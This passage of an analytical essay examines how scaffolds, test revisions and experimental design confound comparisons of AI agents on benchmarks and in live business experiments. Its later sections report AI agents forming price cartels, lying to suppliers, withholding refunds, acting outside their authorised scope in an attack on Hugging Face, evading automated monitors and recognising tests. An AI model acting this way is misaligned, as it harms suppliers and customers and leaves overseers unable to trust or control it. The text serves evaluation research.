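If $\sigma$ is $30, running each combination for four weeks would measure the model's effect of $65 with a standard error of $15, which is precise enough. An interaction of $10 would equal two standard errors only after 144 weeks of each combination, so a live experiment can detect only large interactions.

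Live experiments seldom report either bridge run because both have drawbacks. Using the old model in the new shop makes the business run worse than necessary, while using the new model in the old shop means withholding fixes the organisers already know about. Both runs also take weeks of staff time and are less interesting to report than the latest agent in the latest set-up. Benchmarks can test every combination more cheaply, as Agent Market Arena did with several agent designs and several models.

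### How much scaffolds matter

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. In September 2026, its organisers published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories.

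The scaffold also changed how much the reasoning setting mattered. In the Standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In the Provider Adapter, they stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with effort set to "none". An experimenter who tested effort in only one scaffold would have been wrong about its effect in the other.

*OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology site TNW, describes how this led to a misleading comparison. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Both the model and the scaffold had therefore changed, as in the office shop.

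OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) does, however, provide a rough bridge run. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. If its score rose by the same ratio on the games where it scored 7.8%, it would reach about 22%. Of the total gain of 92 points, the upgrade from Sol to Astra would then account for 55 in the Standard harness and about 77 in the richer one. So TNW is right that the comparison was unfair, but its headline overstates the case, because the model very probably explains more of the gain than the scaffold does. This estimate is rough, since the settings may affect scores differently on the public games and OpenAI's scaffold was not identical to the Provider Adapter.

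*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested 9 models on 9 benchmarks, in 21,730 attempts. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so using only one scaffold would have favoured one developer's models. Testing GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and testing Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

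In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed a larger set of the leaderboard's results, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They estimated how reliably the results rank agents on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Depending on the benchmark, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents (a particular model in a particular scaffold), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for models judged apart from their scaffolds. The same data can therefore show with confidence which agent is best while leaving it unclear which model is better.

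More tasks would barely help. Even with endless tasks, the reliability of a model ranking cannot exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2 / n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance due to how well each model suits each scaffold, and $n_a$ the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.50 with one scaffold, 0.67 with two and 0.80 with four. In the leaderboard's data, endless tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. Most of its benchmarks used only two scaffolds, so the estimates are uncertain, but the argument carries over to live experiments. Keeping one shop open for another year adds more weeks in the same scaffold, which cannot show how the model would do in a different one.

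More capable models may not depend less on their scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The results contradicted a prediction, registered before testing, that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, at 28 percentage points, compared with 6 for GPT-5.5. Opus's gap falls to 14 points if attempts affected by a software fault are counted as failures instead of being left out. Part of the gap may also come from the web tools, which were different in the simplest scaffold.

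Other tests found that the scaffold had only small effects on success rates. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the model developers' programming agents in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of resamples of the data. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports differences of 0 to 8 percentage points in the share of tasks solved, although the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The research centre imec found that three programming scaffolds each solved 44% to 53% of its tasks.

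These results are compatible. The programming scaffolds all let the model read files, run code and see the outcome, and once an agent can do these things, refinements add little. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the Standard harness discarded reasoning that the model needed for its next move. According to OpenAI, Sol had to work out the game again after every action. A scaffold probably matters most when it withholds something the task requires. This applies to many of the live experiments, because running a shop or a fundraiser takes weeks and depends on what the agent remembers.

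### Pokémon on two livestreams

The livestreamed Pokémon games show how hard it is to keep a scaffold fixed over a long series. From early 2025, viewers could watch Claude play the video game Pokémon Red. An independent developer, Joel Zhang, built a separate stream for Google's Gemini, which got further in the game than Claude had. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* argues that nobody could tell from this whether Gemini was the better player, and quotes Zhang's warning that the two models had different tools and received different information.

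In May 2025 Zhang restarted his stream so that Gemini would begin at the same time as a new Claude model. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the stream's own page, tells viewers not to treat this as a serious race. The shared start removed one difference, but the models still had different scaffolds. Gemini's included a helper agent that worked out how to solve the game's boulder puzzles.

Comparing one Claude model with the next has the same problem. Levine quotes a list of changes the stream's maintainers made for Claude Opus 4.5, such as stopping its navigation tool from crossing floor tiles that spin the player around. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* mentions further changes for Opus 4.7. A reader asks in the comments on that post whether earlier Claude models would do better in the new scaffold. The answer is that nobody knows for certain, because the game takes too long and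 costs too much to repeat.

Zhang's post *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a much better comparison he ran later, with both models playing the same game at the same time on his stream. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro collected all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final opponent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 4. Each model played only once, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The scaffold probably didn't favour the newer model either, since Zhang had developed it while Gemini 2.5 Pro was playing.

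### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which scaffold a fair test should use. OpenAI recommends running models with the settings it uses in its own products, because it trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize designed its Standard harness to be minimal and the same for every developer, which makes weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its technical point is sound, because a scaffold that is identical for all models can still suit some of them badly.

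The two choices measure different things. A fixed scaffold $S$ gives

$$f(M_2, S) - f(M_1, S)$$

which is what users gain if they replace the model and change nothing else. Giving each model its best scaffold yields

$$\max_S f(M_2, S) - \max_S f(M_1, S)$$

which is the gain for users who are willing to rebuild everything around the new model.

The second quantity is harder to measure because nobody can try every scaffold. In practice, "best" means the best one someone found in the time available, and people usually spend more time on popular new models. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, the blogger qingze objects that testing a game-playing agent with many custom aids measures the engineer and the model together. Some of these aids read the player's position from the game's memory, so the model never has to find it on the screen.

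Choosing the best of several noisy results also inflates the score. If three scaffolds are equally good and each result has random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the highest of the three will on average be $0.85\sigma$ too high. With the standard deviation of $30 used above, a model tested for one week in each of three scaffolds would appear to earn about $25 a week more than an equally good model tested in one. To avoid this, experimenters can choose each model's scaffold in preliminary runs and then measure the model's performance with that scaffold in new runs.

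A very good scaffold can also hide differences between models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with Strands Agents' own scaffold and scored 99.95%. The official score for Opus 5 is 30.16%. Nobody appears to have verified the claim, but if it is right, Opus 5 and Astra look equal in their best scaffolds and far apart in the Standard harness. That gap would still matter to anyone choosing between them for a new kind of task.

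ARC Prize now publishes both results, clearly labeled, which is the best solution where the budget allows it. If the budget for a live re-run covers only one, the re-run should keep the old scaffold when its purpose is to learn what the new model changed. Keeping the old scaffold matters even more for propensities, because the scaffold includes the instructions, and a new prompt that forbids lying might raise an agent's honesty without any change in the model. If the purpose is to find out what current agents can do, the re-run should use the best available scaffold. Tekofsky describes the aim of the 2026 fundraiser similarly, as running the newest models to see how they do with full autonomy.

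### How a series can survive a change of test

Even an experimenter who wants to keep everything fixed eventually has to replace the test, because it becomes too easy for newer models. METR had to replace the test it uses to measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks, which grew from 170 to 228, and switched to different software for running them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-measured 14 of the 33 models in METR's series. Some results, in minutes, are below.

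| Model | Old tasks and software | New tasks and software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

When METR measured both models with the new tasks, the time horizon grew by a factor of 1.5 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. Comparing GPT-5's result on the old tasks with Opus 4.5's result on the new ones would have overstated that growth as a factor of 2.3 (from 138 to 320 minutes).

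No single conversion rate would have fixed this, since GPT-4's result fell by more than half while GPT-5's rose by more than half. A series therefore needs several linking models, ranging from weak to strong. The two models that link the versions of Vending-Bench are both strong, so that link is much less reliable.

METR also separated the effect of the tasks from that of the software. It ran three models with both sets of tasks in both systems, which fills all four cells. For o3, the results in minutes were:

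| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks added 22 minutes in the old software and 41 in the new. The difference between these increases may be chance, because the uncertainty is large (the 78-minute estimate could be anything from 39 to 150). The bridge runs allowed METR to conclude that the software explained only a small part of the changes.

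The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although no model had become more capable in the meantime. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still displays both the old and new series, so readers can see how much the trend depends on the test.

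A change in the method of analysis can also shift a series. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less. An organisation can apply such a correction to all its models only if it has kept the raw results as well as the final scores.

Researchers have to link the old and new tests while the old one can still distinguish between models. If two models both complete every old task, their old scores can't show how the tests relate at that level. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even the enlarged task set was nearly too easy within weeks of its release.

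### Designs for live experiments

Nobody can restart a real shop from the same position, but experimenters can make the comparison between models fairer. The simplest way is to run the old and new models at the same time in two similar places. Anthropic had two vending machines in San Francisco during phase two, so it could have assigned one to each model, with separate agents and the same scaffold. Both would then have operated in the same season, with customers in a similar mood.

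If one machine has a better location, swapping the models between machines halfway through removes the advantage. Suppose the new model is worth $d$ more per week than the old one, and site A is worth $a$ more than site B. If the new model spends the first month at site A, it leads by $d + a$ before the swap and $d - a$ after it. The average is $d$, whatever the value of $a$. The drawback of a swap is that each model takes over its predecessor's stock, customers and reputation, as happened in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where the second version inherited a shop in which everything was free.

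Running two sites in parallel costs twice as much as running one, and one site deliberately gets the weaker model. The sites can also influence each other, since customers who find a trick at one machine will try it at the other, and two AI fundraising teams would compete for the same donors. But if a team of 2025 agents had worked beside the 2026 team, the novelty of AI fundraising would at least have worn off equally for both.

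An organisation with several sites can instead upgrade them one at a time, in random order. Each site eventually gets the better model, which makes this easier to justify to the people who run the business. Suppose, again with invented figures, that shop A gets the new model and its weekly profit rises from $40 to $100. Over the same weeks, shop B keeps the old model and rises from $50 to $80. Something other than the model probably added about $30 at both shops, so the upgrade deserves credit for

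$$(100 - 40) - (80 - 50) = \$30$$

and not for the full $60. This assumes that both shops would have followed the same trend without the upgrade, which is doubtful with only two shops and more plausible with ten. The organisers also have to leave the scaffold alone during the rollout, or change it everywhere on the same day. Anthropic kept improving its scaffold throughout phase two, so even a staggered upgrade would have been hard to interpret.

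#### Scripted customers and rates per opportunity

Scripted test customers would solve the problem that real customers get tired or learn. The organisers write a set of attempts in advance, such as a request for an unjustified refund, a false claim that a manager approved a discount, and a forged company document. Testers who pose as ordinary customers then present the same attempts to each model. To distinguish a model that gives in to 25% of attempts from one that gives in to 10%, with the usual 80% chance of success, the organisers need about

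$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.90)}{(0.25 - 0.10)^2} \approx 97$$

attempts for each model. At five a day, that takes about four working weeks. Testers should spread the attempts out and vary the wording, because an agent that remembers one forgery may become suspicious of the next. A script also covers only the tricks its writers thought of, and nobody planned in advance to convince a vending machine that it was a Soviet model from 1962. The organisers therefore still need real customers to discover new failures.

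For encounters with real customers, failures per opportunity are more useful than profit, but the mix of opportunities has to be comparable. Suppose crude tricks work 10% of the time and clever ones 50% of the time on each of two models. If the first model faces 80 crude and 20 clever tricks, 18% will succeed. If the second faces 20 crude and 80 clever ones, 42% will. Reporting the rates for crude and clever tricks separately removes the difference, but requires someone to read and classify every attempt, preferably without knowing which model was involved. Profit is still worth recording, since an agent could avoid every discount failure by refusing to sell anything.

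#### Records of help and old transcripts

A log of human help would measure the agent's autonomy, which Project Vend and the store did not do. Each entry should record the time, the minutes spent, who started the exchange and the reason. The reason matters most because it separates corrections of the agent's mistakes from routine work such as stocking shelves and giving required approvals. The organisers should also decide beforehand when staff may step in. If staff expect more from a new model, they may wait longer before helping it, and the log would show an improvement that came from their behaviour. Hiding the model's name from staff would reduce this bias. Each entry takes a few minutes, so busy staff will sometimes skip it, and the log misses cases where a clerk ignores a bad instruction without telling anyone.

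The cheapest design uses existing records. Researchers can remove the models' names from the transcripts of an old run and a new one, mix them together and have the same grader judge them all by the same written criteria. This prevents a change in standards from being mistaken for a change in the agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues did something similar on a large scale when they used language models to search 1,634 transcripts from 36 combinations of model and scaffold for shortcuts, broken instructions and other behaviours. They then checked a sample of the flagged cases by hand.

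Checking flagged cases reveals false alarms but not failures that the grader missed, so someone also has to read a sample of the unflagged ones. The grader may recognise a model by its style and may score its own developer's models more leniently. Regrading makes the measurements comparable, but the circumstances still differ, so it can't separate the model's effect from that of the other changes. It also can't recover what the old scaffold never recorded. Still, any group that has kept its transcripts can regrade them, even years later.

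### Retired models and models that have read the news

All the designs that need the old model must be run before its developer withdraws it. METR could not re-measure some of its older models because they had been withdrawn. It measured two others on its new tasks shortly before they were withdrawn, but only with the old software. A model still available under the same name may also differ from the original. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that some resellers offer compressed versions.

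The best time for a bridge run is therefore the week of the upgrade, when both models are available and the old shop still exists. Experimenters can also include an open-weights model, such as Kimi K2.6, in every re-run. They can store a copy and run it unchanged for as long as they have suitable hardware, so if its results change between two re-runs, something other than the model has changed. The model will eventually be too weak for harder tasks, so experimenters need to introduce a successor while the old one can still do some of the work.

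A newer model may also have been trained on reports of the earlier experiment, since Anthropic's shop, its tungsten cubes and the illegal onion contract were widely covered. If it refuses to trade onion futures, the refusal might come from training on the law or only from training on the story. Agents can also look things up. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which agents taking a web research test found the correct answers online.

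A bridge run can help distinguish these two routes. An old model run again today can search the current web, but its training ended before the reports appeared. If it does better than before in the old scaffold, information on the web is a likely cause. If only the new model avoids the famous mistakes, it may have been trained on the reports, or it may be more capable.

To separate real robustness from familiarity with the earlier experiment, experimenters need unpublished traps. Suppose a new model rejects forged board minutes like the Journal's 90% of the time, but rejects an equally convincing forged letter from an insurer only 60% of the time. Its real robustness to forgery is then closer to 60%, and familiarity with the story probably explains much of the difference. The organisers would have to write new traps for each re-run and keep some out of their own reports, which makes it harder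 for outsiders to check the results. Blocking searches for the earlier experiment is easier, but it doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

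## Whether repeated runs can serve as early warning

A fair comparison between an old model and a new one shows what changed, but it serves as a warning only if it reaches people while they can still act to prevent a problem. Andon Labs says it runs live businesses partly to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm.

An early-warning signal has to meet four requirements:

- **Timing:** it appears before the harm, with enough time left to act.
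- **Relevance:** it tracks the harm in question and not some other kind of bad behaviour.
- **Reliability:** it separates real change from noise.
- **Action:** someone has committed in advance to respond to it.

### Results that arrive after the release

| Experiment | Model | Release | Result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 30 weeks |
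| Project Vend, phase two | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 11 weeks |
| AI Village fundraiser | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 24 April 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Vending-Bench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 | None |
| Vending-Bench | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | None |
| Vending-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 25 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 5 days |

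The table dates the fundraiser by the last day of the campaign, and Tekofsky's comparison with 2025 came later. The release date of Opus 4.8 comes from The New Guard's newsletter *Show Your Work*, which appears to place it on the day Anthropic closed a funding round. The dates for Opus 5 come from TechFeed.

Eleven weeks is long compared with the time between model releases, so a developer may already have replaced a model by the time a live experiment on it produces a result. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the models in a test published on 25 November 2026, 12 weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

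Let $H$ be the time from a model's release to the first serious harm, $D$ the time from release to the published result, and $A$ the time people need to respond. The time to spare is

$$W = H - D - A$$

If the harm comes 60 days after release and a response takes 14 days, the developer needs the result by day 46. A result that arrives 80 days after release, as Project Vend's did for Sonnet 4.5, is 34 days too late. A result on release day leaves 46 days to spare, and one two weeks before release leaves 60. The earlier result also gives the developer better options, because before release the developer can retrain the model or hold it back without taking something away from customers who have built on it.

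Andon must have had Opus 4.8 before its release, because it ran the model at two effort levels and published the results on release day. It also tested Opus 4.6 early enough for Anthropic to describe the results in the system card. But testers often get little time. Anthropic gave Apollo Research a first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later, less than two weeks before the release. A month-long shop or fundraiser takes longer than that. Anthropic's own office shop may be an exception, since its customers are staff, who could deal with an unreleased model without outsiders learning about it.

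Even a test shortly before release can be too late, because developers use and test their models internally first. METR's investigation found that OpenAI's agents carried out the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. In such a case $H$ can be negative, and only a test of an earlier version of the model could have given warning.

### What the runs could have told a reader before the summer of 2026

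The attack was one of several incidents in the summer of 2026 in which, according to the developers, agents acted outside their authorised scope on real systems. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reports that OpenAI decided to slow its development of frontier models afterwards. The shops, fundraisers and trading seasons run up to the end of June had given some hints of agents' tendency to exceed their authorised scope, but had not measured it.

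The hints were cases of agents exceeding their role. In 2025, Andon Labs caught an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 trying to license algorithms from MIT by email. The agent was acting on a customer's false claim to have a budget of $1 million, and a human reviewer stopped the email. Another agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer chairman. The unauthorised job offer in Anthropic's shop and the AI Village's 300 emails were similar cases. These agents overreached by writing to people or promising them things, and none of them broke into a computer system.

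Most of the set-ups gave the agents no chance to get around access controls. An agent in Alpha Arena could only open, hold or close positions. In Vending-Bench the wholesalers are simulated, and an agent can lie to them using only the email tool it is supposed to use. The AI Village is the most relevant of the experiments because its agents had real computers and the open internet, but the organisers had asked them to raise money and did not record attempts to get around access controls as a separate result.

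Andon looked for some related behaviour on its vending machines. By August 2025 it had seen no agent try to collect sensitive information from customers or refuse maintenance. In one deployment, two agents had worked under a CEO agent for months without trying to overrule or sidestep it. These observations were reassuring about those agents, but by the summer of 2026 they were weak evidence about current ones, because developers had since released several new generations of models.

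How much reassurance silence gives depends on how likely the test was to reveal the problem:

$$\frac{P(\text{tendency} \mid \text{silence})}{P(\text{no tendency} \mid \text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{tendency})}{P(\text{no tendency})} \times \frac{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{tendency})}{P(\text{silence} \mid \text{no tendency})}$$

A simulation with nothing to break into will produce no break-ins whether or not the model has the tendency, so the last fraction is 1 and the result should not change the reader's estimate. If a run in a live shop would reveal the tendency one time in five and never raise a false alarm, a reader who thought it 30% likely that a model had the tendency should lower that to about 26% after a run with no break-ins. The lack of break-ins in these experiments was therefore almost no evidence that the models would stay within their limits elsewhere.

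The signals that did appear could have misled a reader about which company's models to watch. Andon had found several Claude models less honest than GPT-5.5. Anyone who treated conduct in the shop as a guide to conduct in general would have worried more about Anthropic's models than about OpenAI's. That would have been a reasonable guess in June, but the best-known incident of the summer involved OpenAI's agents. (The agents may have had little in common with GPT-5.5.)

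A reader could also have drawn the much broader conclusion that agents under strong pressure to reach a number sometimes do things their owners would not want. This turned out to be right, but it included no model, target or date, and it would have seemed just as plausible if nothing had gone wrong that summer.

Another kind of test gave more direct evidence about agents exceeding their authority than any shop's accounts did. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was at times "overly agentic" when it wrote code or operated a computer, and took risky actions without first asking the user. It also found that the model had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Calling these findings a prediction would still be hindsight, since they concerned one company's model and Anthropic judged that none of its findings should affect the release.

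### False alarms and misses

Suppose a developer treats a model that forms a price cartel in one third of its runs as normal and wants to catch a model that does so in three quarters of them. These are close to the rates Andon observed for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The developer decides in advance how many runs with a cartel will count as an alarm. With $n$ runs and a threshold of $k$, the chance of an alarm is

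$$P(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}$$

where $p$ is the model's true rate. Setting $p$ to one third gives the risk of a false alarm. Setting it to three quarters gives the chance of catching the worse model, and the rest is the chance of a miss.

| Runs | Alarm at | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 or more | 21% | 10% |
| 5 | 4 or more | 5% | 37% |
| 12 | 7 or more | 7% | 5% |
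| 12 | 8 or more | 2% | 16% |

With five runs, the developer has to accept either many false alarms or many misses. Twelve runs are much better if the true rates are as far apart as these. If the worse model's rate were 50% instead of 75%, a developer using twelve runs and a threshold of seven would miss it more often than not.

The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often models really get worse. If one release in five is worse, about 48% of alarms will be false with five runs and a threshold of three, compared with about 22% with twelve runs and a threshold of seven.

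False alarms also accumulate over a series. Andon reported on seven Claude models between February and September 2026 and looked at three main kinds of misconduct: price-fixing, lies to suppliers and withheld refunds. That makes 21 checks. If every model were normal in every respect and each check had a 6.6% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.066)^{21} \approx 76\%$$

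The checks are not independent, so the real figure would differ. Even so, a long enough series will nearly always contain something that looks like a warning.

Profit has the same problem. If the margins on Andon Labs' leaderboard are standard errors, Opus 5's lead of $245 over Opus 4.7 has a standard error of about $2,400. GPT-6 Astra's lead of $5,895 over GPT-5.6 Sol is more than three times its standard error, so the benchmark can detect a large jump in skill, but that jump is a warning only to people who worry about AI getting better at running a vending business.

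A precise definition of misconduct makes these counts more reliable. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 lied by this definition when it multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old supplier's prices. Merely misremembering a price doesn't count as a lie, because otherwise a more forgetful model could look more dishonest.

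### A habit that disappears and comes back

Any warning system could miss the return of a problem if its users relax after one good result. On 28 May, Andon reported that it could find no deception by Opus 4.8, and someone watching the trend might have concluded that Anthropic had solved the problem. Twelve days later, Fable 5 was inventing offers from competing suppliers again.

The series of Claude models from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5.5 shows how poorly one release predicts the next. Leaving out Mythos Preview, for which the details are unclear, there are six steps from one model to its successor. A forecaster who always expected the same result on lies to suppliers as last time would have been right three times out of six, no better than a coin toss. One who had ignored the latest result and always expected lies would have been right five times. (This simple rule is easy to choose now, but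 nobody had reason to choose it when the series began.)

Price-fixing changed even more sharply. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against other models, Andon Labs reports, while Opus 5.5 did so in none of four. If the two models were equally prone to collude, the six games with a cartel would all fall to Opus 5 by chance only once in

$$\binom{10}{4} = 210$$

tries. So even a few runs can reveal a very large change. The rivals were different, which weakens the comparison, but Opus 5.5 also considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. That makes its clean record more informative than one from a model that never faced the choice. If the occasions were independent, its true rate of giving in is probably below 10%.

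OpenAI's models changed in the opposite direction. Andon says that GPT-6 Astra never lied, but that the later GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model it had seen lie to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. A developer's good record is therefore not a reason to skip testing its next model, and repeated runs are more useful for checking each release than for predicting how the next one will behave.

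### Who acts on the result

Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy to decide how much protection a model needs. The system card for Opus 4.6 lists the tests the policy requires, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to do AI research autonomously. Vending-Bench is not one of these tests. It appears in the chapters on capabilities and alignment, so cartels or unpaid refunds in its runs could not have triggered stronger protections, however often they occurred.

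Anthropic used Andon's findings more informally. It advised developers about such instructions and examined Andon's transcripts to find out why the model had behaved as it did. Andon shared the transcripts briefly and only for this purpose, presumably to keep them out of later training, where they could have spoiled the test. Andon's early warning reached the right people before the release, but they responded with advice, and Anthropic still released the model.

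Andon's findings may have had more influence on a later model. When Opus 4.8 came out, a co-founder of Andon wrote in a post listed on Backlist that they had "played a small part" in its making. Petersson says the model's system card describes Anthropic's removal of some business training. If the co-founder was referring to that change, it would be the best example of a developer acting on a repeated run. It would also suggest that the response was temporary, since the deception returned with Fable 5.

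Adding Vending-Bench to the policy would not guarantee a response either. Anthropic had set benchmark thresholds for ruling out that a model could do a junior researcher's work. When Opus 4.6 roughly reached them, the company relied on its impressions of the model's longer work and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace such a researcher. That may well have been right, because the benchmarks tested short tasks. But a trigger is weaker than it looks if people can reinterpret it once a model reaches it. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the model two releases later, points out another limit. Its author was not surprised that Opus 4.8 set off no triggers under the policy, because Mythos already existed. A framework designed to detect new extremes of capability can miss changes in how a less capable model behaves.

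OpenAI responded more clearly under its own framework, though to a different kind of test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to cross the company's Critical threshold, which covers models that can find unknown software flaws and exploit them in well-defended systems largely on their own. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users. It later abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The August slowdown, by contrast, was a response to an actual break-in rather than to a warning.

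The people who run the live experiments have acted on their own findings more readily, as with the AI Village's approval rule and the required cost checks in Anthropic's shop. These changes protected the experiments and the people around them but did not affect which models developers released.

### The UK institute's unchanged test

The UK AI Security Institute comes closer to an early-warning system. It has successive models attack the same simulated computer network, which it calls a range, and reports how many of ten attempts each model completes. This test is directly relevant to break-ins, and because the range does not change, a higher count is easier to attribute to the model. However, the test only measures ability, and a model that can break into a network may still not do so.

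Chance can also strongly affect the results of only ten attempts. A model that completes none of ten could still have a true success rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. If the next model completes three, the difference could still be luck, since with two equally capable models, all three successes would fall to the newer one about 11% of the time. For a dangerous ability, though, the first success matters more than the comparison, because it proves that the model has the ability.

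The institute would have to keep its scaffold constant, as well as its range. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in all 10 with improved software. An alarm based on the number of successes in ten attempts would have gone off even though the model hadn't changed.

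The institute has also repeated tests of propensity. Before Opus 4.6 was released, it spent three working days checking whether the model would sabotage AI safety research and compared it with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In results published by Anthropic, the institute found no sabotage, and refusals to help with safety research fell from about 60% for the older models to 26% for Opus 4.6. The tests gave rates on stated tasks before release, which none of the shops did.

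But a fixed test of how models tend to behave becomes less trustworthy as models learn to recognise it. When the institute showed Opus 4.6 a single conversation, the model identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The institute also warned that a model might sabotage research only very rarely, or only when it was confident nobody would catch it.

### Discovering problems and warning of them

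The best argument for live experiments is that they turn up problems nobody had thought to test for. Anthropic's report on Project Vend makes this case when it values the "sheer variety of unexpected situations" the shop produced. Someone designing a benchmark probably wouldn't have thought of the onion contract or the vote that made an employee CEO. Once people know about such a failure, they can test every new model for it.

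Sceptics can reply that a late and noisy signal makes it easy to invent explanations. If a new model earns less and lies less, people can say that it has become more ethical or too weak to cheat. If it earns more and lies more, they can see a dangerous drive to win. If it earns more and behaves well, they can conclude that safety and profit are compatible. Each explanation may be true, but people who choose one after seeing the result have not tested it. Journalists add to the problem when they judge a model on a few simulated games, though TechRepublic did caution that Opus 5's results did not prove how it would behave in a live business.

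The sceptics are right about the runs so far. None of the live experiments met even the timing requirement. Vending-Bench meets it and could meet the reliability requirement with more runs, but nobody has committed to act on its results, and it is relevant mainly to dishonest or anticompetitive business conduct. Such conduct is itself harmful, and a company about to let an agent negotiate with suppliers could use Vending-Bench as a warning today. The proponents' argument supports keeping the live experiments as a source of new tests, while giving less weight to year-to-year comparisons of their totals.

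### What to fix in advance

A usable warning system would start with one named harm, such as collusion with competitors, and one test that gives the agent real opportunities to cause it. Before the new model is available, the developer and the tester would write down the scaffold, the rival models, the definition of a failure, the number of runs and the threshold for a warning. They would also agree on a test date that leaves time to respond. If the harm could occur inside the company, the test has to come before staff give the model access to real systems.

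A test in two stages would save runs. The tester first does five runs and stops if fewer than three contain a cartel. Otherwise it does twelve fresh runs and raises the alarm if at least seven of them do. With the rates used above, the risk of a false alarm is

$$0.210 \times 0.066 \approx 1.4\%$$

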